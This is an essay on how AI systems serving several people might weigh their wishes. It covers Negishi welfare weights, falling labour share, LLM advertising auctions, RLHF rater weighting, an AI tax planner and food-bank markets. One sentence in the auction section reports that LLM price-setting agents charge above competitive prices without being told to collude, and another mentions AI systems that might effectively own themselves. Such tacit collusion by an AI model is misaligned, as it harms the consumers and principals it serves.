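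Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, discuss several measures of social welfare as possible goals for an AI, including the sum of utilities with equal weights, the utility of the worst-off person, and total consumption in dollars, whoever gets it. For small changes, an AI that maximized total consumption would make the same choices as one with Negishi weights.

Computer scientists also use Negishi's theorem to check their calculations. *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* (2019) approximates markets that are too large to solve exactly and proves that the result comes close to maximizing the Negishi-weighted sum. This guarantee protects poor buyers less than rich ones. If Ana's weight is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, a shortfall of 0.01 in the weighted sum could mean a loss of 0.0125 for Ana or 0.05 for Ben.

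None of these papers works out what an AI with Negishi weights would do for its principals, so the arithmetic about Ana and Ben's AI is an inference from the theorem, not a finding from AI research.

### Why an efficient AI needs weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who must agree on what a shared machine will do, such as a couple with a household robot or two countries with a powerful AI. A policy specifies how the machine responds to whatever it observes. Critch proves that a policy maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with no negative weights, if and only if no other policy is better for both parties.

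The proof assumes that the machine can toss a coin. Suppose a robot car can take Ana to work, which gives her 10 units of utility and Ben none, or take Ben, which does the reverse. It can also drop both halfway, which gives each of them 4. No weights would make the car choose the halfway drop, but that option isn't efficient, because a coin toss for the whole ride gives each of them 5 on average. Coin tosses fill in any dent in the efficient frontier, so every point on it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

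Harsanyi's 1955 theorem leads to the same formula, and the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. According to the post, an AI that combines people's preferences in any other way may choose something worse for all of them. For example, if the robot car always tried to maximize the worse-off passenger's utility, it would drop both passengers halfway, although both would rather toss the coin.

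*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the common view that an AI with many principals should maximize their combined preferences. But a designer who wants efficiency, and whose principals agree about the facts, can hardly avoid maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities.

Fixed weights are not enough if the principals disagree about the facts. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 units of utility to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, while Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Both prefer to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each then expects 27 units instead of the 20 from an even split.

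A robot that looked at the cake and then applied equal weights would always cut it in half. To carry out the plan that both prefer, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the camera shows. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's and she gets all of it. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them, and a market where they could place that bet would produce the same result.

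Efficiency does not determine the weights that Alice and Bob start with. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient. Equal weights are a choice too. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that even a plain average, such as a program's accuracy across all its users, implies a view about who should get what.

### Eighty hours for Ana and twenty for Ben

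Suppose that Ana has $80 and Ben has $20, and they share an AI that can do 100 hours of work. With logarithmic utility, their Negishi weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If each person's utility from the AI's work is the logarithm of the hours they get, the AI divides its time so that

$$\frac{0.8}{h_A} = \frac{0.2}{h_B},$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are Ana's and Ben's hours. Ana gets 80 hours and Ben gets 20. They would get the same hours in a market if each spent the same share of their money on the AI's time. With equal weights, each would get 50 hours.

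Some decisions can't be split between people. Ana wants the AI to sand her floor tonight, and Ben, who lives below her, wants to sleep. Ben prevails only if he would gain more than four times as much utility as Ana. Suppose the sanding would raise Ana's utility by 0.02 and lower Ben's by 0.07. With weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, the weighted gain is 0.016 and the weighted loss is 0.014, so the AI sands the floor.

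Ben may therefore win far fewer than 20 percent of such conflicts. If every conflict mattered equally to both people, he would never win. If each person's stakes varied independently and uniformly between zero and the same maximum, he would win one time in eight. A designer who wanted Ben to prevail in a fifth of all conflicts would have to add turn-taking or a lottery.

With logarithmic utility, a group's total weight is its share of the wealth, however many people belong to it. In a town of 1,000 people where ten residents own 80 percent of the wealth, those ten have a total weight of 0.8 and the other 990 have 0.2. (With an η of 2, the ratio would be almost 1,600 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.) If the AI is deciding whether to run delivery drones over the town, the 990 can block them only by each losing more than four times as much utility as each of the ten would gain. If another 1,000 people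 with no money moved in and also hated the noise, their objections would have zero weight.

### What counts as an endowment

The AI's work is worth money, so its owner has a larger endowment and a larger weight. Suppose Ana and Ben each spend half of their wealth on the AI's time and half on everything else. An hour of the AI's time then sells for $1, and its 100 hours add $100 to the $100 they already have between them.

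| Who owns the AI's time | Ana's wealth | Ben's wealth | Weights, Ana : Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in proportion to their money | $160 | $40 | 0.80 : 0.20 |
| Ana and Ben, half each | $130 | $70 | 0.65 : 0.35 |
| Only Ana | $180 | $20 | 0.90 : 0.10 |
| Only Ben | $80 | $120 | 0.40 : 0.60 |

An instruction to use Negishi weights does not specify which row applies. If a company sells the AI to Ana and Ben together, the contract may determine the row. It is much harder to say who should own an AI that learned from the writing of millions of people, or one that a government paid for with taxes.

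Computing power could become the endowment that matters most. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If a computer can do an accountant's daily work for $4, employers won't pay an accountant much more than $4 a day.

Labour's share of income also falls towards zero in this model, because computing power keeps growing. Suppose that everyone's work together is worth as much as the output of ten computers. Workers then get half of all income when there are ten computers and 1 percent when there are 990. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo also suggests that much of today's work may never be automated because it is not essential to growth. So people could keep their jobs and still lose nearly all of their Negishi weight to the owners of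 computers.

The owner might not be a person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. If a trading program controlled $900 that no person had a claim to, and Ana and Ben had $100 between them, a strict copy of the market would give the program 90 percent of the weight. A designer could restrict the weights to people, but then the AI would no longer copy the market.

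### When wages fall

Most people's main endowment is their ability to work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this is why the economy mostly provides what people want. People who want coffee can reliably buy it because they have money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work. If AI replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and the economy will respond less to what they want.

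Labour's share of income has already fallen in the United States. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at 66.2 percent of nonfarm business income in late 1960 and 53.7 percent in early 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A different measure, all pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026), so 2026 will probably be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half.

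AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in labour's share so far. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent gains in productivity predate AI. But the figures show that labour's share can change a good deal within a lifetime, which matters to anyone who wants to base lasting weights on it.

Suppose $60 of Ana's $80 comes from capital and $20 from wages, while Ben gets $2 from capital and $18 from wages. Now suppose AI cuts all wages by 90 percent. The table also shows what happens if AI makes capital more valuable as well.

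| | Ana has | Ben has | Ben's share | What Ben would get with a fixed weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $80 | $20 | 20% | $20 |
| Wages fall by 90% | $62 | $3.80 | 5.8% | $13.16 |
| Wages fall by 90%, capital doubles | $122 | $5.80 | 4.5% | $25.56 |
| Wages fall by 90%, capital grows tenfold | $602 | $21.80 | 3.5% | $124.76 |

If the AI is designed to reset its weights to match current wealth, much as RICE does in every period, Ben's weight drops from 0.2 to 0.058 when wages fall, even though his wishes are as strong as before. He gets 5.8 hours of the AI's time instead of 20. To win a yes-or-no conflict, he must have over 16 times as much at stake as Ana, instead of four times.

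In the last row, Ben is slightly richer than he was at the start but has less influence than in any other row. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their purchasing power but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The second row, where Ben is left with $3.80, is closer to absolute disempowerment.

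This can happen even when wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages even as labour's share declined. If output grew from $100 to $180 and the wage bill from $60 to $72, workers would be 20 percent richer, but their share would fall from 60 to 40 percent. Someone who lived entirely on an average wage would lose a third of their Negishi weight. According to the paper, a falling labour share also increases inequality because capital ownership is so uneven.

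People's preference for human work could slow the decline. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) observes that a concert needs human performers even if robots can play just as well. If machines made everything else so abundant that people hardly wanted more of it, people might spend most of their money on human work, and labour's share could even rise. The essay concludes that this probably won't happen, because other things will also stay scarce, such as land, minerals and the time to enjoy a concert. Even if labour's share stayed high, a few star performers might get most of it, which would leave Ben's weight as low as before.

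### Fixed weights as insurance

A fixed weight protects Ben from the fall in wages. Ana and Ben would each get a constant share of the total, like the two farmers who could have pooled their harvests, and Ben would have $13.16 instead of $3.80 after wages fell. A market would produce the same result if Ben had been able to insure his wages in advance.

But the right fixed weight depends on how likely people thought the fall was when they took out the insurance. Ben's 20 percent is correct only if nobody saw it coming, because protection against it would then have cost him nothing. With logarithmic utility and shared beliefs, his Negishi weight is the average of his shares of wealth in each possible future, weighted by the probability of each. If the chance that wages would fall was one half,

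$$w_B = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.058 \approx 0.129.$$

Ben would then get 12.9 percent whether or not wages fell. If everyone had been 90 percent sure that wages would fall, he would get only 7.2 percent. When a designer fixes the weights can therefore matter as much as the decision to fix them. An AI with weights from 1990 would give workers much more than one with weights from a year when everybody expected automation.

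Ana and Ben may also disagree about the future. Suppose that Ana is 90 percent sure that wages will fall and Ben is 90 percent sure that they won't. As with the cake, an efficient AI would let them bet. Ben would get about 44 percent of everything if wages didn't fall, but only about 1 percent if they did, less than the 5.8 percent he would have had without any agreement. The arrangement is efficient judged by their own beliefs, since both wanted the bet. But it would ruin Ben for being wrong about the labour market, which experts also disagree about.

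Patience has a similar effect over longer periods. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality. Until now, capital and labour have depended on each other. In their example, hammers lose value when there are not enough hands to use them, and this has kept the gap between the rich and everyone else from growing indefinitely. If machines can run without workers, the heirs of the most patient investors could end up owning nearly everything.

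Fixed weights would not prevent this, because each weight multiplies a family's utility discounted at the family's own rate. Suppose Ana's family discounts future utility by 1 percent a year and Ben's by 3 percent. An AI with fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would respect Ben's wish to have more now and less later. After a century, his family's share would have fallen from 20 percent to about 3 percent. Ben would have chosen this decline for his great-grandchildren, who would not have chosen it themselves.

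### The case for weighting by wealth

People who own a lot are more likely to agree to share an AI if it gives them a lot. Critch emphasizes that each party has a fallback, which is the best it can do without an agreement. If the terms are bad enough, the parties will build separate machines. If the parties are countries, that could lead to an arms race that leaves less time for safety.

Suppose Ana could afford an AI of her own that does 80 hours of work and Ben could afford one that does 20, while a shared system would do 120. With equal weights, each would get 60 hours, so Ana would refuse to share. With Negishi weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Ana would get 96 hours and Ben 24, and both would be better off than with their own AIs.

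This argument doesn't pick out a single set of weights. Ana would accept anything above 80 hours and Ben anything above 20, so any ratio between 2:1 and 5:1 would work, including the 3:1 they would get by splitting the 20 extra hours evenly. The acceptable weights depend on what each party could do alone, which wealth measures only roughly. A poor country with a large army may have a strong fallback, while a rich person who can't build an AI may have a weak one. Critch also warns that the parties have a reason to exaggerate their fallbacks. And although the argument explains why Ana would agree to these terms, it gives no reason to think she deserves them.

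Another argument for Negishi weights is that they respect property. An AI with equal weights and access to both bank accounts would move $30 from Ana's to Ben's, while one with Negishi weights would leave the money where it is. But a designer can keep equal weights and forbid the AI to take people's money, just as a climate modeller can combine equal weights with a ban on transfers. The AI could then still divide its work equally between Ana and Ben.

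That ban may be harder to enforce than it sounds. Suppose Ben wants to sell his bicycle, which is worth $10 to him and $14 to Ana, and the AI negotiates for both of them. With equal weights, the AI would push the price towards $14, because Ben needs the money more. With Negishi weights, it would have almost no reason to prefer one price to another. An AI that handles people's shopping, contracts and investments has thousands of chances to shift money like this. As in climate models, Negishi weights remove the motive to use any of them.

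Defenders can also point out that giving Ana and Ben 50 hours each is inefficient, because Ana would gladly pay for some of Ben's hours. But the AI can fix this just by letting people sell their hours, without weighting Ana more heavily. If Ana starts with $80 and Ben with $20, Ben would sell her 15 hours for $15, leaving him with $35 and 35 hours and her with $65 and 65 hours. Both prefer this to the equal division of hours, and the outcome matches the row of the earlier table in which each of them owns half of the AI.

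An AI that weights people equally has to judge how much things matter to them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a planner can avoid this by ascribing the same utility function to everyone. Governments arguably do this when they help the poor without measuring anyone's feelings. The AI would then need to know only how rich its principals are, which Negishi weights also require.

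### The case against it

The AI may itself cause people to lose their endowments. Suppose it can automate Ben's job, which would cut his wages from $18 to $1.80 and leave him with $3.80 in all, while Ana, who employs him, would gain. If she pays him nothing, the decision depends on how the AI compares her gain with his loss:

| How the AI compares gains and losses | Ana's gain must exceed |
|---|---|
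| In dollars, or with weights reset along the way | $16.20 |
| With fixed Negishi weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | about $41 |
| With equal weights | about $341 |

An AI that adds up dollars treats Ben's lost wages as a transfer to his employer, so it accepts his loss if there is any further saving. Korinek and Balwit include such wage losses among the effects on other people that an AI should consider, but they add that a system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Fixed weights protect Ben better than adding up dollars does, and equal weights protect him far more.

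The usual reply is that governments should make up for such losses with taxes and payments. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine several ways to do this, including taxes on computing power, public investment funds, and windfall clauses, under which AI companies would share exceptionally large profits. Any of these could change the weights greatly. In the case where capital grows tenfold, a government that took 30 percent of all capital and divided it equally between Ana and Ben would raise Ben's share from 3.5 to 17.4 percent, assuming nobody saved less as a result.

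Governments might not do this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they depend on their work and taxes. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so redistribution might become harder just as more people came to need it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, governments would have more time to respond. But a designer who relies on later redistribution to make Negishi weights acceptable still runs the risk that governments won't carry it out.

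The weights are also a poor guide to things that people do not buy and sell. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples are a right to fair treatment and caring for one's own children. An AI at a school could decide which child to help first by estimating what each family would pay, but few people would think that a child's turn should depend on that.

A defender could answer that an AI should use Negishi weights only for goods that people normally buy, and follow fixed rules elsewhere. Korinek and Balwit describe human rights in this way, as a set of entitlements that people agree on even though they disagree about much else. Limiting the weights to market goods seems sensible for an AI that divides computing time among paying customers. But a general-purpose AI makes both kinds of decision all day. It may book a haircut and then advise a town on where to build a clinic, so someone has to tell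 it which decisions the weights apply to.

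## How existing systems weight people by money, by head or by need

Designers of AI systems and allocation schemes already decide how much each person's wishes count, even if they never mention welfare weights. Some researchers propose letting advertisers pay to influence a language model's answers. Companies train chatbots on ratings from hired workers. In one simulation, a tax planner gives more weight to people with lower incomes. American food banks bid for donations in a currency they can't spend elsewhere.

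The table shows how much influence each method would give Ana, who has $80, and Ben, who has $20, if both have logarithmic utility.

| Method | Influence, Ana : Ben |
|---|---|
| Bids in dollars | 4 : 1 |
| One rating each | 1 : 1 |
| Equal weight per rating, if Ben rates nine times as many answers | 1 : 9 |
| Weights inversely proportional to income | 1 : 4 |
| Equal budgets in an internal currency | 1 : 1 |

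### Auctions for a language model's words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction that lets several advertisers influence each draw. Every advertiser submits its own language model and a bid. If advertiser $i$ bids $b_i$ and its model gives the next token the probabilities $p_i$, the auction draws the token from the average

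$$q = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Suppose an airline's model gives the word "fly" a 90 percent probability of coming next and a hotel's model gives it 10 percent. If the two companies bid the same amount, the combined probability is 50 percent. If the airline bids $4 and the hotel $1, it is 74 percent.

This average is also the solution to a planner's problem. Dütting and colleagues measure how far the result is from what each advertiser wants, multiply that distance by the advertiser's bid, and minimize the total. With the measure that leads to the formula above, this is the same as maximizing

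$$\sum_i b_i \sum_t p_i(t)\,\log q(t),$$

where $t$ runs over all possible tokens. The inner sum has the role of an advertiser's utility, and the bid has the role of its welfare weight. Because this utility is logarithmic, influence is proportional to the weights, just as a weight of 0.8 gave Ana 80 of the AI's 100 hours.

If people bid what a small benefit is worth to them, each bid equals the person's utility gain multiplied by their Negishi weight, so the auction favours the rich in the same way. If Ana and Ben would gain equally from getting the text they prefer, Ana bids four times as much. The auctioneer doesn't need to know how rich they are, because their bids reflect it.

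Dütting and colleagues tried the method with a version of Google's Bard model, which wrote advertisements for a fictitious airline and a fictitious resort in Hawaii. Both companies appeared in the text when the airline's share of the bids was between 40 and 75 percent. At 25 percent, the text did not mention the airline. A small share of the weight can therefore have no influence on the finished text, even though it changes the probability of every word.

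Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that an advertiser could pay for every word leading up to its brand name and then lose the auction for the name itself. Advertisers could also gain by submitting a model that misrepresents what they want. In their own auction, MOSAIC, advertisers value whole replies. A program writes a number of candidate replies, and each advertiser reports what each one is worth to it. The program then picks a reply at random, with better odds for replies that have a higher total value. With enough candidates, this maximizes

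$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big] - \tau\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_i$ is what the reply is worth to advertiser $i$, and $D$ measures how far the resulting model $\pi$ departs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a model that serves only the user. Since the values are in the same unit as the payments, a dollar counts the same for every advertiser, as it does under Negishi weights.

The user doesn't bid. The platform protects the user's interests by choosing τ, the penalty for departing from the user's model. Suppose two replies would be equally likely without advertising, and one is worth $2 to a music school and the other $1 to an instrument shop. The school's reply appears 73 percent of the time if τ is 1, but only 56 percent if τ is 4. The platform therefore decides how much influence the user has, while advertisers' influence relative to one another depends on money.

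The MOSAIC auction sets payments so that every advertiser does best by reporting honestly. Soumalias and colleagues tested it in 1,250 runs with two advertisers each. With 20 candidate replies, it came close to the ideal mix but used about five times as much computation as an ordinary query. They derived the advertisers' values from the probabilities in the advertisers' own models, not from real budgets, so the tests don't show what happens when one advertiser is much richer than the other.

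Both auctions keep an important strength of markets by giving influence to whoever would pay most for it. But they leave the poor with less influence, and they can also hurt people who do not take part. Soumalias and colleagues point out that someone who skips an ordinary auction loses nothing, whereas here everyone is affected by the same reply. If a small clinic cannot afford to bid, the chatbot may recommend its competitor.

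The bids may also be a poor guide to what people would pay. A company's bid depends on how much its customers can spend, so a resort for millionaires can outbid a hostel that more people would like to hear about. Competition may be weak too. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), language models that set prices end up charging more than the competitive price even without instructions to collude. Models that bid for influence might likewise learn to keep their bids low.

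### Whose ratings train a chatbot

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program then fits scores to the answers so that those picked more often score higher, and the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable. The program treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct judgement.

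When people want different things, the procedure becomes a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. Borda count measures how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' ratings therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, even though knowing about it could determine whether a poorer student can afford college.

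Suppose 80 of 100 users have high incomes and would each gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot left the grant out, while the other 20 would each lose 10.

| How the designer decides | For leaving it out | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Counting ratings | 80 | 20 |
| Equal weights | 80 | 200 |
| Negishi weights, high-income users twice as rich | 160 | 200 |
| Negishi weights, high-income users four times as rich | 320 | 200 |

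Equal welfare weights keep the grant in. Negishi weights with logarithmic utility also keep it in if the income gap is small, because a bid reflects how much is at stake as well as how rich the bidder is. Counting ratings gives each person one vote, but this differs from equal welfare weights because it leaves the grant out however much the poorer students would lose.

Developers also do not necessarily give each person one vote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce its data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of an early Anthropic dataset, or 4 percent each on average. Those raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest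 preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

If every rating counts equally, the people who rate the most have the most influence. If Ben compares 900 pairs of answers and Ana compares 100, Ben has nine times her influence. To count people equally, a designer could divide the weight of each rating by the number of ratings its rater gave. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages one of its measures both ways, per pair of answers and per rater, and finds differences of less than one point in every category. The choice between the two affects the result only when the busiest raters rate differently from the rest. Counting raters equally still leaves out everyone the company did not hire, including most of the people who will use the chatbot.

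Scoring answers from 0 to 100 raises another problem, because one rater may use the whole scale while another stays between 40 and 60 and so has less effect on the average. This is the old problem that utility has no common unit. *PEBS* (2026) argues that pooling such scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person, so it estimates a separate scale adjustment for each rater. That can correct for differences in how people use numbers, but someone who gives only middling scores may really care less.

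A majority can also determine the answer every time. If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, a chatbot that simply maximizes the score always gives the first. In practice, developers also penalize large departures from the original model, which softens this effect. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that ties how often each answer appears to the share of people who like it best. With perfect proportionality, the two answers would appear 51 and 49 percent of the time. The token auction would produce the same split if everyone bid the same amount and had a model that always gave their favourite answer.

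The method can only approximate this, because different populations can produce the same pairwise comparisons. It also measures proportionality using only first choices. If everyone's second choice were a good compromise, a chatbot that alternated between the two favourites would not offer it.

Pooled ratings are efficient in a limited sense, because if every rater prefers one answer to another, that answer gets the higher score. But raters cannot trade influence as they could in a market. Someone who cares about medical advice but not about poems cannot give up their say on poems for a larger say on medicine. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. MOSAIC's payments prevent this.

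### A tax planner that favours low incomes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy with a tax planner. Four or ten simulated people gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Better builders earn up to three times as much per house as others. Each person's utility rises with coins and falls with work, and they learn by trial and error how to increase it. The planner learns at the same time, setting tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each year and sharing the revenue equally.

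In one version, the planner maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with weights

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of coins a person has. Zheng and colleagues describe this objective as utilitarian, but utilitarians normally use equal weights. These weights go in the opposite direction to Negishi's. The simulation has an η of only 0.23, so the value of a coin falls slowly as people get richer. If Ana has 80 coins and Ben has 20, the weights compare as follows:

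| Weights | Welfare weight, Ana : Ben | Value of a coin for Ben relative to one for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi | 1.4 : 1 | 1 |
| Equal | 1 : 1 | 1.4 |
| Inverse income | 1 : 4 | 5.5 |

For small changes, inverse-income weights are equivalent to equal weights with an η of 1.23. The British Treasury's Green Book uses a similar value, 1.3, so the planner's treatment of money is less unusual than its weights suggest.

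Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the income distribution and how much people reduce their earnings when taxes rise. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula. In the full simulation, it raised the weighted sum by 8 percent more than the formula did with four people, and by 2 percent more with ten.

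The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anybody else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income led that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the gatherers who sold these materials earned less too. With four people, the planner settled on high rates for middle incomes and lower rates just above and below them. High earners responded by moving income between years to pay less tax.

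In an earlier paper, also titled *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner's taxes raised a measure of equality by 47 percent compared with an economy without taxes, while total income fell by 11 percent. A planner that valued every dollar equally would count the lost income and credit people with the work they no longer had to do, but would give no value to the gain in equality. The market for wood and stone operates with or without the taxes, but an income tax, unlike a lump-sum transfer, reduces the incentive to work.

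*TaxAgent* (2025) uses a large language model as the tax planner and also reports better results than Saez's formula. Zheng and colleagues warn that their own results are not ready for real policy, since the simulation leaves out much of what people do and care about. Still, the experiments show that a designer can give the poor more weight and let a program find the taxes, without first working out how everyone will respond.

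### A market with equal budgets

A designer who likes markets but not the existing distribution of wealth can pool the goods, give everyone the same amount of an artificial currency, and let them buy what they want at market-clearing prices. Economists call this competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. In the earlier market for x and y, Ana and Ben would each get 50 tokens and buy what a planner with equal weights would give them.

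The outcome is efficient, and neither person prefers the other's basket, because each could have bought it. Unlike a planner with equal weights, the designer doesn't need a common scale for utility. But without such a scale, the market doesn't adjust for need. Someone who has to spend 30 tokens on medicine gets the same 50 as everyone else.

Some business schools give students a fixed budget of points to bid for popular courses. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes a larger scheme that adjusts budgets for need. Feeding America, an American nonprofit, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year among some 210 regional food banks. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue. It aimed to provide the same amount of food per client, but it did not know what the food banks already had, so it would offer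 potatoes to Idaho when the warehouse there was full of them.

Prendergast helped design the replacement. Food banks now bid for truckloads with "shares", which buy nothing else. Feeding America chose not to use real money because food banks in wealthy areas can raise more of it. Instead, it bases each food bank's budget of shares on the number of poor people in its area, so budgets are roughly equal per client. Auctions take place twice a day, and every night Feeding America redistributes the spent shares among all food banks in proportion to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly.

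In the bidding, one pound of cereal unexpectedly cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already got plenty of produce from local donors. Well-supplied food banks bought less food, chose more expensive kinds, and left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. The worse-supplied food banks received 66 percent more of the cheaper food and 10 percent more of the expensive food than under the old system.

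Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the new system raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million by choosing food closer to them, and food donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. Altmann, in *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, also finds a gain, using the bids to estimate what each food bank needed at different times and then simulating the old queue for comparison. The change was worth as much as 17.1 percent more food, though only about 85 percent of food banks were better off.

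The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). Prendergast attributes their success partly to unusual conditions. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, and food banks take part for years, so a food bank that loses one auction can save its shares for a later one. Equal budgets would work less well for a one-time decision, such as where to build a town's only hospital.

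A closed currency also prevents some mutually beneficial trades. A food bank with more shares than it needs cannot exchange them for a refrigerated truck, even if another food bank is willing to sell it one. Feeding America gives up trades like this so that access to food does not depend on money.

### Equal shares of computing power

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed something similar for AI. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reported that under "universal basic compute", everybody would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate. By 2026, according to Weeks, Altman was speaking more broadly of collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", and OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund.

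The right to resell makes this different from the food bank system. If Ana and Ben each get 50 hours of an AI's time and cannot sell them, Ana's $80 has no effect on how much of it she gets. If they can sell them, Ben sells Ana some of his hours, and the Negishi weights are 0.65 and 0.35 because Ana's other wealth still counts. The weights become more equal as computing power becomes more valuable. If the 100 hours were worth $900 instead of $100, equal shares would leave Ana with $530 and Ben with $470, and the weights would be 0.53 and 0.47.

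Someone also has to issue the shares, and a company that decides how much computing power a share buys could change everyone's budget at once. TechSpot expects close scrutiny of any such scheme, especially if OpenAI controls it. Feeding America faced a milder version of this concern. It put eight food bank directors on the group that designed the rules and created a committee to which any food bank could appeal for more shares. None had appealed by the time of Prendergast's 2017 article.
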